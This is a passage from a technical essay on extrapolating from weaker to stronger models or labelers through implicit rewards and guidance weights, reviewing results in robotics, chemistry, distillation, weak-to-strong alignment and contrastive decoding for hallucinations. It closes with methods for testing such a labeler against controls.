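The same equation recovers a reward from any two policies. If the novice is the reference and the expert is the best policy, the reward is β log(p_expert / p_novice) plus a constant. Researchers call this the implicit reward, and it is β times the contrast. With the contrast as the reward, a penalty of 1 gives the expert. Dividing the penalty by w gives

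p_w ∝ p_novice × (p_expert / p_novice)^w

which is the extrapolated labeler. A weight of 2 therefore halves the penalty, and a weight of 4 cuts it to a quarter.

In the misconception example, 95 percent of novices and 60 percent of experts hold the wrong belief. The implicit reward is log(40/5) = 2.08 for the right answer and log(60/95) = −0.46 for the wrong one, so reducing the penalty lets the policy move further toward the right answer. For the easy fact, which 99 percent of novices and 95 percent of experts get right, the reward is −0.04 for the right answer and 1.61 for the wrong one. Only the penalty keeps the policy on the right answer. When the penalty drops below 0.36, which corresponds to a weight of 2.78, the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

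Raising the weight never lowers the average implicit reward, whether or not the answers improve, because the average rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward across the policy's answers, and a variance cannot be negative. Any two policies define an implicit reward, even those of two doctors who differ only in how they phrase their answers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning beyond Teacher* that the better policy need not have come from training the reference policy, and that the two can even be models of different sizes.

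In the headache example, where specialists overrate a new syndrome, the implicit rewards are 0 for stress, 1 for the medicine and 1.5 for the syndrome, so the average implicit reward keeps rising even at weights where accuracy falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, which means maximizing an imperfect reward so strongly that results get worse.

### Tasks where the environment keeps score

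In control tasks, such as steering a simulated robot through a maze, the environment shows whether the agent succeeded. Frans and colleagues base their theory for such tasks on an action's advantage. This is the future reward expected after the action, minus the future reward usually expected in that situation, assuming the reference policy makes all later decisions. A positive advantage means the action is better than the reference policy's average choice.

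Their method attaches a "good" label to recorded actions and contrasts a network's predictions with and without the label. The earlier guarantee requires that the label's probability never fall as the advantage rises. In each situation, the guided policy then shifts probability toward actions with a higher advantage, so its average advantage cannot be negative. A standard result in reinforcement learning implies that the guided policy's total expected reward is at least as high as that of the recorded behavior.

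Frans and colleagues also state that a higher weight always improves the policy further, which is true for a single decision. Over several decisions, their argument supports only the claim that a higher weight raises the average advantage in each situation, measured against the recorded behavior.

An invented example shows the difference. Doctors can either treat a patient immediately, which cures half of patients, or order a test first. Patients who are tested are cured if and only if the doctor reads the test correctly. The recorded doctors order the test for half of their patients and read it correctly only 10 percent of the time. Suppose the label's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of the advantage.

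| Weight | Orders the test | Reads it correctly | Patients cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (recorded doctors) | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 23% | 39% |
| 2 | 31% | 45% | 48% |
| 4 | 17% | 86% | 56% |
| 10 | 2% | 100% | 51% |

With any positive weight, the policy cures more patients than the recorded doctors do, but it cures fewer with a weight of 10 than with a weight of 4. The advantage of ordering the test is calculated as if the recorded doctors will read the result, and they usually misread it. Raising the weight therefore steers the policy away from ordering the test, even as it learns to read the result well. Always ordering the test and reading it correctly would cure everyone.

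High weights can also lead an agent into situations that are rare in the recordings, where the network's predictions are less reliable. Frans and colleagues warn of this, and their guarantee doesn't cover errors in the learned predictions.

Their main experiments don't require estimates of advantage. They label each recorded action with a goal that the agent later reached. The network imitates what agents did before reaching that goal when it is given the label, and what they did in general when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the labeled prediction to the unlabeled one is proportional to the chance that the action leads to the goal. Suppose going left leads to the goal 10 percent of the time and going right 20 percent, and the recorded agents chose each equally often. Then two-thirds of those who reached the goal had gone right, which is odds of 2:1. A weight of 3 cubes those odds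 to 8:1, so the guided agent goes right 89 percent of the time.

The table compares success rates at weights of 1 and 3 on some of their 24 tasks.

| Task | Weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a giant maze | 4% | 30% |
| Moving one cube, using camera images | 13% | 37% |
| Handling several objects, using camera images | 25% | 40% |
| Steering a humanoid robot through a medium maze | 8% | 19% |
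| Moving two cubes, using camera images | 10% | 7% |
| Moving a point through a maze with teleporters | 46% | 41% |

Across all 24 tasks, the average success rate rose from 17 to 22 percent. Success rates rose on 17 tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on four. Frans and colleagues also applied the contrast to both policies in a two-level version, where one chose intermediate goals and the other pursued them. The success rate rose from 23 to 64 percent in the humanoid maze but fell from 75 to 57 percent in moving a point through a large maze. These comparisons show an improvement over imitating successful attempts in general, not necessarily over the best recorded attempt.

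Success usually rose with the weight but sometimes fell past a certain point, probably because the agent had moved too far from the recorded behavior. In experiments with estimated advantages, the best weight ranged from 1 to 3 on nine tasks. It was 1 on three of them, so extrapolation didn't help on those three. On nine other tasks, where the recordings came from an agent exploring its surroundings, the best weight ranged from 3 to 30. More varied recordings may leave more room to move away from average behavior.

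Using one network for both predictions also worked better than using two, especially at high weights. Frans and colleagues suggest that extrapolation benefits from shared representations. The result also fits the earlier calculation that errors common to both predictions cancel in the contrast.

Researchers have used similar methods for other agents. *GATS* (2024) contrasted an agent's predictions with and without a written instruction, and found that a weight of 1.5 consistently improved performance. *π∗0.6* (2025) used a method called RECAP to train a robot controller with advantage labels. According to *ExToken* (2026), RECAP first learns to estimate advantages from recorded attempts, then trains the controller to imitate actions with the label as an input. Because the label identifies poor actions, RECAP can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones, and it can repeat the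 process with new experience.

*π∗0.6* adjusts how high an action's advantage must be to be labeled "good", instead of raising the weight. High weights can push a robot's movements to their extremes and make it behave aggressively. A stricter threshold improves the expert condition, but the controller still imitates actions in the data. The hospital could similarly give the endocrinologist's best answers a special tag, if it could identify them.

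An older approach learns the reward from ranked demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning* trains a policy to imitate a demonstrator and adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions, assuming that noisier behavior is worse. It then learns a reward that ranks less noisy attempts higher and trains a policy to maximize that reward.

Contrasting a policy with a noisier copy of itself can only sharpen it. A learned reward can do more because it scores outcomes rather than the policy's choice of action. Suppose noisier copies of a driver complete fewer laps in an hour. A reward that learned from this to favor distance would rank a faster drive above every demonstration, and the driver could learn by trial and error how to achieve it. But if noise also makes the copies honk less, the reward might favor honking, and the trained driver would honk more than any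 demonstrator.

### Scoring many sources at once

A contrast can also combine many sources, as long as each has a score. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) trained a small language model to write chemical formulas as text. Its input could include up to 25 properties of the desired molecule, such as its weight or number of rings. During training, they hid some or all of the properties at random, so the model also learned to write molecules without being given those properties.

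A user then supplies a reward that says how to trade the properties against each other. The method takes a sample of property lists from real molecules, scores each by its reward, and adds the following to the log-probability of each possible next token:

γ × average of [score × (log p with the list − log p without it)]

Lists with above-average reward have positive scores and serve as the experts, while those with below-average reward have negative scores and serve as the novices. The strength γ sets how far to move. The calculation is similar to finding a reliability direction from many labelers, except that a chemistry program computes the scores exactly.

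Peysakhovich and Berman tested 24 rewards. In the table, 0 is the average reward of the unguided model, and 1 is the reward of the best property list they could find within a realistic range.

| Method | Average result |
|---|---|
| Contrast using 2 property lists | 0.16 |
| Contrast using 8 lists | 0.44 |
| Contrast using 64 lists | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 |
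| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 |
| Asking for the best list directly | 0.73 |

Using more lists helped, probably because it averaged out the peculiarities of each one. Without retraining the model, the contrast did about as well as 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but each token required a separate prediction for every list.

A few extreme results inflate the average for reinforcement learning. On a reward for large, drug-like molecules, its average was 2.84, compared with 0.59 for the contrast. The medians were much closer, at 0.59 for 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 0.56 for the contrast with 64 lists. Reinforcement learning produced some molecules very unlike any in the training data, and Peysakhovich and Berman are unsure whether this counts as exploiting the reward or legitimate success.

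Asking for the best list directly usually worked better than the contrast. The main exceptions were rewards for combinations of properties that are rare in real molecules. For example, drug-like molecules with little affinity for fat are uncommon. Asking for them directly gave −0.14, worse than the unguided model, while the contrast gave 0.59. This supports following a trend among labelers instead of asking for a better labeler.

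The improved policy could not easily be used to start another round. Briefly training the model to imitate its guided predictions gave reinforcement learning a head start, but longer imitation made the model collapse. Alternating between guidance and reinforcement learning was also unstable. Peysakhovich and Berman think this is because the predictions used for the contrast no longer matched the molecules the updated model wrote. For labelers, this suggests that treating the extrapolated labeler as a new expert and extrapolating again would be risky without new data.

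### Mathematics and code with checkable answers

Yang and colleagues directly tested whether extrapolation can surpass the expert on questions with known answers. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a language model with 4 billion parameters, one on mathematics problems and the other on programming tasks. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each trained copy then served as the expert, with the original model as the novice.

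Yang and colleagues use distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The student writes its own solutions, and the teacher's log-probabilities provide feedback on every token. They prove that ordinary distillation of this kind maximizes the implicit reward with a penalty of 1. They then extend the method by multiplying the reward by λ, which is the same as the weight w.

The student also started as the original model. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems and three programming tests. A program checked the mathematics answers.

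| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (novice) | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher in the same subject (expert) | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, weight 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, weight 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

At a weight of 1.25, the student outscored its teacher on all seven tests. Undertraining doesn't explain this, because another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's mathematics score only to 46.9 percent, while the student needed just 50 steps of distillation.

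The gain is still much smaller than the contrast would suggest. The teacher scored 30.6 points higher than the original model in mathematics, so extending the improvement by a quarter would have added almost 8 points if accuracy rose linearly, but it added 2. At a weight of 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student exploiting tokens whose log-ratio is biased upward.

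The student's solutions also became longer as the weight rose, perhaps because the implicit reward favors length. Longer solutions may help with hard mathematics, but the contrast extends the trend whether or not they do.

Some of the improvement could come from sharpening, because Yang and colleagues sampled all solutions at a temperature of 1. In a related experiment with both teachers, they found that extrapolation made the student's predictions more spread out, which is evidence against sharpening. But they attribute the extra spread to longer answers, so a comparison with the teacher at lower temperatures would be more conclusive.

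That related experiment combined the two teachers' abilities in one student. With a weight of 1.25, the student scored 47.7 percent in mathematics and 62.0 percent in programming, slightly better than each teacher in its own subject. With a weight of 1, it scored 46.4 and 60.6 percent.

Yang and colleagues also tested ExPO, an earlier method that extrapolates a model's parameters with the same arithmetic as Neon. It moves the trained model further from the original one without more training. They tried strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, roughly equivalent to weights of 1.25 and 1.5. With one teacher at a time, ExPO scored 45.8 percent in mathematics and 61.0 percent in programming, just below the teachers. With both teachers combined, it scored 45.0 and 62.6 percent, which was worse than distillation in mathematics but better in programming.

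The choice of novice mattered when the teacher and student differed in size. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a weight of 1.25 raised the 4-billion-parameter student's math score from 42.6 to 45.3 percent, still far below the teacher's 59.7. The novice was the student's original version, so the contrast reflected differences in size as well as training.

In another test, Yang and colleagues distilled one of their 4-billion-parameter teachers into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Results were better when the novice was the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning than when it was the student's original version. This agrees with the experiments on damaged image generators, where the weaker model helped only if it had the same faults as the stronger one.

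### Answers that other models judge

Many questions have no answer that a program can check, so developers often use another model to judge the responses. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses two versions of a small language model to improve a larger one on such questions. Its method, ConG, first aligns the small model by training it to give responses that people or judge models prefer. The version before alignment is the novice, and the aligned version is the expert.

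ConG then trains the larger model in two stages. It first trains the model on responses generated by contrasting the two small models. In the second stage, the larger model writes its own response to each prompt, and ConG trains it to prefer the contrastive response.

The score for each token is

log p_aligned − (1 − α) log p_unaligned

and the usual cutoff removes unlikely tokens. Dividing the score by α gives the standard formula with a weight of 1/α, so a coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 2. As with Chang and colleagues' version, the raw score is the extrapolated prediction at a higher temperature, here 1/α.

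The table gives the larger models' average win rates on two tests of open-ended responses. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested model's response. The small models had 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones had 7 or 8 billion.

| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary responses from the aligned small model | 35.9% | 27.2% |
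| First stage of ConG | 48.0% | 36.7% |
| Both stages of ConG | 52.7% | 41.6% |

The contrast also helped the small models when they learned from their own contrastive responses. The small Qwen model scored 37.8 percent after ordinary alignment, 42.4 after the first stage of ConG and 45.5 after both stages. By this measure, it surpassed the expert used in the contrast. The small Llama model gained less, rising from 31.3 to 32.2 and then 34.6 percent.

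Length accounts for some of these gains. Judges tend to prefer longer responses, so one of the tests also includes win rates adjusted for length. The larger Qwen model's unadjusted win rate on that test rose by 21.7 points, from 30.2 to 51.9 percent, but its adjusted rate rose by only 10.7, from 32.3 to 43.0. Llama gained 13.1 points unadjusted and 10.2 adjusted.

Accuracy on questions with known answers barely changed. After both stages, the larger Qwen model's score went from 80.4 to 80.2 percent on school mathematics and from 71.8 to 71.4 on a broad knowledge test. Llama's scores on the same tests went from 75.3 to 75.7 and from 63.8 to 63.5. The paper presents this as evidence that ConG does not harm general ability. However, judges' approval rose substantially with no measurable gain in accuracy. The small models differed in their preference training, so the contrast between them mainly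 captured what makes a response preferred.

Coefficients of 0.3 to 0.5, or weights of about 2 to 3.3, gave the best results. Larger coefficients, which bring the weight closer to 1, reduced the gains. The paper's formula implies that large coefficients weaken the contrast, although the paper at one point says they overemphasize it. A separate reward model gave the contrastive responses high scores even at coefficients close to 0, which make the weight very large. This is weak evidence that very large weights are safe, because the reward model may share the biases that the contrast enlarges.

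ConG helped more when the pair of models was closer in size to the model it trained. A 7-billion-parameter pair improved a 7-billion-parameter model more than a 1.5-billion-parameter pair did. But the larger pair also writes better responses, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the extra improvement came from similar size.

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, apply a small pair's contrast to a larger model without training the larger one. Their method, AlignGraft, works on image and video generators and aims for

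p_w ∝ p_large × (p_aligned / p_unaligned)^w

where the ratio comes from the small pair. The large model is outside the pair, so a weight of 0 leaves it unchanged and a weight of 1 applies the full contrast.

One pair consisted of a small image generator before and after training on GenEval, a test that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. Training raised the small model's score from 0.63 to 0.93. Adding the contrast at a weight of 2 raised the large model's score from 0.68 to 0.90. On object positions alone, the large model improved from 0.28 to 0.91, slightly above the trained small model's 0.90. Another pair differed by training on a score that predicts human preferences. With that pair's contrast, the large model surpassed the trained small model on three of four measures of preference or visual appeal.

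When Xie and colleagues varied the weight from 0.5 to 8, five of six scores rose and then fell, which they describe as over-optimization. The sixth, which measures how accurately the generator renders written words, leveled off. The small models had been trained on two of the scores that fell. In theory, those two should not have fallen, because raising the weight never lowers the average implicit reward. So either the contrast must have stopped matching the reward that produced it, or the sampler departed from the formula. Xie and colleagues note that the small models' ratio is meaningful only for images that all three models could plausibly produce.

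## How to test an extrapolated labeler

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* raised judges' approval of a model's answers with almost no change in accuracy. A hospital that wants more accurate diagnoses therefore needs a stricter test than approval, and the most direct one is to withhold the best labeler's labels from the extrapolation.

The hospital removes all the endocrinologist's answers from the training data and trains the model on the answers from the students and general practitioners. It then extrapolates from the students through the general practitioners on new questions, using a weight fixed in advance. Finally, it compares the results with the endocrinologist's answers and with the true answers to gold items. No published study appears to have done this with human labelers.

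On the tumor question, the log-odds of the right answer are −1.39 for students and −0.62 for general practitioners. A weight of 1.55 reproduces the endocrinologist's log-odds of −0.20, a probability of 45 percent. A weight of 2 gives the right answer a probability of 54 percent, which is further from hers but ranks the right answer first.

### Matching the hidden expert

Agreement with the hidden expert shows that the trend continues as far as her, but she may be wrong. Suppose students diagnose the tired patient correctly 80 percent of the time and general practitioners 90 percent, so extrapolating with a weight of 2 gives 95 percent. The endocrinologist is right only 60 percent of the time because she is quick to suspect a hormone disorder. The extrapolation would score poorly against her answers, even though it is more accurate than any of the labelers.

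The score also depends on which expert the hospital hides. *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020) trained networks on tumors that one radiologist had marked, then tested them against the marks of that radiologist and two others. Agreement among the three was only about 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and all the networks scored higher against one of the other two radiologists than against the one whose marks they were trained on. Some mismatches also come from the expert's own inconsistency, since Guan and colleagues found that doctors often change their grade on a second look.

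The example of the tired patient also shows why success at one level of skill doesn't guarantee success at the next. The test gives 95 percent because predictions improve from students to general practitioners. In actual use, the hospital would extrapolate from the general practitioners through the endocrinologist, which gives 20 percent because of a habit of the endocrinologist, whom the test left out.

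In chess, the low-temperature models of Zhang and colleagues surpassed their players at the two lower rating limits but not at the highest. That experiment tested sharpening, but the hospital could use the same design to test extrapolation. It could hide the best labeler, then the best two, and so on, to see whether the gain is smaller when the best remaining labeler is more skilled.

A longer step can also fail where a shorter one works. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested an image generator on sizes outside its training range. Guidance strengths up to 4 improved accuracy but extended the range by only two of the tested sizes. At strengths of 10 and above, accuracy on the unseen sizes stayed below 10 percent. The result comes from a single training run with 20 images per condition.

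### Controls

An extrapolated labeler may beat the best labeler in the data for reasons unrelated to the trend in skill. The hospital can check for this by running simpler methods on the same gold items.

| Control | What it rules out if extrapolation does better |
|---|---|
| Best available source tag, always taking the top answer | The gain came from no longer drawing answers at random |
| The same expert prediction, sharpened to equal confidence | The gain came from confidence alone |
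| Plain average of the labelers | The gain came from canceling independent mistakes |
| Contrast between two equally accurate groups with different styles | The gold items reward a style, or any similar push helps |
| Reliability scores shuffled among the labelers | The procedure finds a useful direction by chance |

To match confidence, the hospital can choose the temperature at which the sharpened prediction's top answer has the same average probability as the extrapolated prediction's top answer. Sharpening can't change the top answer to a single question, so this control matters mainly when the score uses probabilities or when an answer takes many steps.

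The average of all labelers can be a strong baseline. *Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations* (2022) used a model with an embedding for every crowd worker. One version of the model scored higher on gold-standard labels with the average of all the embeddings than with any individual worker's. Computing this average doesn't require a reliability direction, so an embedding extrapolated along one would have to beat the average as well as the best worker.

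For the style control, the hospital could contrast general practitioners who write long answers with equally accurate ones who write short answers. It should run the contrast in both directions, because the gold items might favor either style.

Shuffling requires enough labelers. Three labelers have only six possible orders, so the true order would give the best result by luck one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five labelers. The scores also have to be informative, or the real ones will do no better than shuffled ones. Ghiasvand and colleagues mixed one reliable simulated annotator with nine near-random ones on a science test. Their method estimated the reliable annotator's expertise at 0.74 and the others' at 0.004, but on tasks with only two answers it only weakly separated the reliable annotator from the rest.

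### The dispute over invented objects

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, sometimes describe objects that aren't there. Several methods try to prevent this by contrasting the model's normal prediction with one from a damaged input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. The damage should make the model rely more on language patterns it learned in training, so that subtracting the damaged prediction removes their influence.

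Much of the evidence came from POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where the correct answer is yes for half the questions. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that two simpler effects explain the improvement. The first is a shift toward answering yes. With a damaged image, the model misses many objects and mostly answers no, so subtracting that prediction pushes every answer toward yes.

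To test this, they made two sham methods that don't look for invented objects. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to yes whenever the two probabilities are close. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5 on questions about random objects in one photo collection and deliberately misleading questions about another. The model always gave its most probable answer.

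| Method | Random: accuracy | Misleading: accuracy | Random: "yes" | Misleading: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 87.1% | 80.9% | 39.2% | 54.0% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 78.0% | 46.4% | 63.3% |
| Prompt that asks for yes | 87.6% | 80.5% | 40.2% | 55.9% |
| Yes when the choice is close | 89.6% | 76.4% | 44.2% | 65.9% |

VCD improved results where the model answered yes too rarely and worsened them where it already answered yes too often. The second sham method did the same, and it beat VCD on the random objects.

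The other effect comes from the cutoff that removes unlikely answers. In one example, the model gave the wrong answer, "yes", a probability of 8.8 percent and the right answer, "no", 91.2 percent. If it sampled from these probabilities, it would be wrong 8.8 percent of the time. The usual cutoff removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as likely as "no", so the model always answers this question correctly.

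On the misleading questions, accuracy was 75.1 percent with random sampling, 76.4 with VCD and 76.3 with the cutoff alone. On questions about random objects from the same collection, the cutoff accounted for only 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain. Taking the top answer without contrast was more accurate than all of these, at 80.9 percent on the misleading questions and 89.4 on the random ones. When Yin and colleagues had the model write captions by taking the top token at each step, VCD raised the share of captions with invented objects from 21.6 to 25.4 percent.

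*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* extends the criticism with a sharper control, replacing each question's contrast with the method's average contrast, which contains no information about the individual image. On 9,000 POPE questions, this raised accuracy from 85.0 to 86.5 percent for VCD and from 85.9 to 86.4 percent for SID, so the variation in contrast between questions had lowered accuracy for both methods. For ICD, accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

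The researchers also checked whether their analysis could have detected a useful contrast. They measured how well each method's contrast separated invented objects from real ones among the model's yes answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. VCD scored 0.52, while an artificial contrast that they built to be selective scored 0.89. The hospital could plant a known trend in simulated labels and check that its test detects the trend. Without such a check, a negative result may only mean that the test was too weak.

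Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the closest reply, though a partial one, in *CONCOR*. They accept that the cutoff and the shift toward yes distort the usual tests. They instead tested models on 2,000 images, each paired with five possible objects of which only one was present, and applied the contrast without a cutoff. They also tested AvisC, a method that alters the model's internal representation of the image. The table gives their results for the same 7-billion-parameter model, which answered 71.1 percent of questions correctly without contrast.

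| Method | Contrast favors the truth | Corrected answers | New errors | Accuracy, weight 2 | Accuracy, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

These results support the criticism of VCD but not the claim that contrasts of this kind never help. The two sets of findings on ICD and SID may be compatible, because choosing among five objects is a different task from deciding whether one is present. On POPE, AvisC also recognized more of the objects that were present and reported fewer that were absent, so answering yes more often can't explain its improvement.

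Even with five answer options, a model may favor a certain position in the list, and the contrast might merely cancel that bias. One of the other models was right only 21.8 percent of the time without contrast, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. ICD lowered that model's accuracy to 12.8 percent, so a contrast that works on one model can fail on another.

Researchers have begun to use some of these controls. For example, *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) repeats its tests with the top answer instead of random draws and reports that its method still does well.

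### Counting changed answers

Whether the extrapolated labeler beats a control depends only on the gold items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 400 gold items, the extrapolated labeler gets 22 right that the control gets wrong, and gets 10 wrong that the control gets right. The net gain is 12 items, or 3 percentage points in accuracy.

If extrapolation made no difference, each of these 32 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, like the toss of a coin. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √32, so

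z = (22 − 10) / √(22 + 10) = 2.1

A z this far from zero occurs by chance about 3.4 percent of the time. The exact calculation for 32 coin tosses gives 5.0 percent, so the evidence is borderline. If the true effect is this large, an experiment with 400 items would reach a z of 1.96 slightly more than half the time, and one with about 700 items would reach it 80 percent of the time.

The same net gain can be much weaker evidence. With 82 corrections and 70 new errors, accuracy also rises by 3 points, but z is only 1.0. Ignoring the pairing also wastes information. If the two accuracies were 70 and 73 percent and came from separate sets of 400 questions, z would be 0.9.

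The numbers of corrected and spoiled answers also matter separately. In Chen and colleagues' table, ICD and SID both have a z of almost 11, and SID has the larger net gain. But SID corrected 288 answers and spoiled 81, while ICD corrected 135 and spoiled only 8. If a hospital considers a new error three times as bad as a correction is good, SID's net benefit is 288 − 3 × 81 = 45 and ICD's is 135 − 3 × 8 = 111. Yin and colleagues likewise ask researchers to report how many correct answers their methods spoil.

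### Choosing the weight

The hospital can try several weights on gold items and keep the best, but it then needs different gold items for the final test. If five useless weights each have a 2.5 percent chance of reaching a z of 1.96, the chance that at least one reaches it can be as high as about 12 percent. *SkillDiffuser* (2023), which plans a robot's movements, had a success rate of 39.3 percent at a weight of 1, 46.7 percent at 1.2 and 38.9 percent at 1.8. The narrow peak may be partly luck, because the test used only five episodes for each of three random seeds.

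The cutoff needs the same care as the weight. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the weights and the set of permitted words as parts of the method, so changing either after seeing the results means testing a new method.

A weight chosen in the held-out labeler test doesn't carry over directly to the full set of labelers, because the ideal weight depends on how far apart the two sources are. On the tumor question, extrapolating from the students through the general practitioners with a weight of 1.55 adds 0.42 to the expert condition's log-odds. Extrapolating from the general practitioners through the endocrinologist requires a weight of 2 to add the same amount.

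Gold items can also show whether a large weight is worth trying. On questions with two answers, a labeler with a very large weight always picks the answer that the contrast favors, so its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the contrast favors the correct answer. If that share is below the expert's accuracy, a large enough weight must make the labeler less accurate than the expert. Chen and colleagues' questions had five options, but their results fit this reasoning. Doubling the weight helped ICD and AvisC, whose contrasts nearly always favored the correct answer, and hurt SID and VCD.

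One weight rarely suits every question, so some methods adapt the contrast. *MACD* (2026), which contrasts a video with a partly masked copy, lets the user tune the weight and the cutoff to the data. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes VACoDe, which measures a distance between predictions to choose how to alter the image for each task. A large distance means that the predictions differ, but it doesn't show which one is closer to the truth.

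*Thinking by Subtraction* applies the contrast only where the model is uncertain. That wouldn't help the hospital tell the tumor question from the one about the tired patient, because the endocrinologist is almost equally unsure about both. A separate weight for each medical topic might help, but it would need far more gold items. Spreading 400 items over ten topics leaves 40 per topic, and if 8 percent of answers change, that is only about three changes per topic. Even if all three were corrections, that would happen one time in eight if changes were equally likely to help or hurt.

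### When gold items are scarce

Extrapolation is most useful where no labeler is reliable, which is also where gold items are hardest to obtain. The hospital could use questions whose answers are revealed later, such as when an operation shows whether there was a tumor. But doctors operate mainly on patients they suspect of having a tumor, so those cases may need a different weight from the rest.

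Asking the best labelers to decide the correct answers creates a worse problem. If a panel of endocrinologists voted on the tumor question and each leaned toward yes, the gold answer would be yes, and the test would count the extrapolated labeler's correct "no" as a new error. A panel can show where extrapolation spoils answers that experts get right, but to confirm a correction to a mistake the whole panel shares, the hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on the labelers' judgment.
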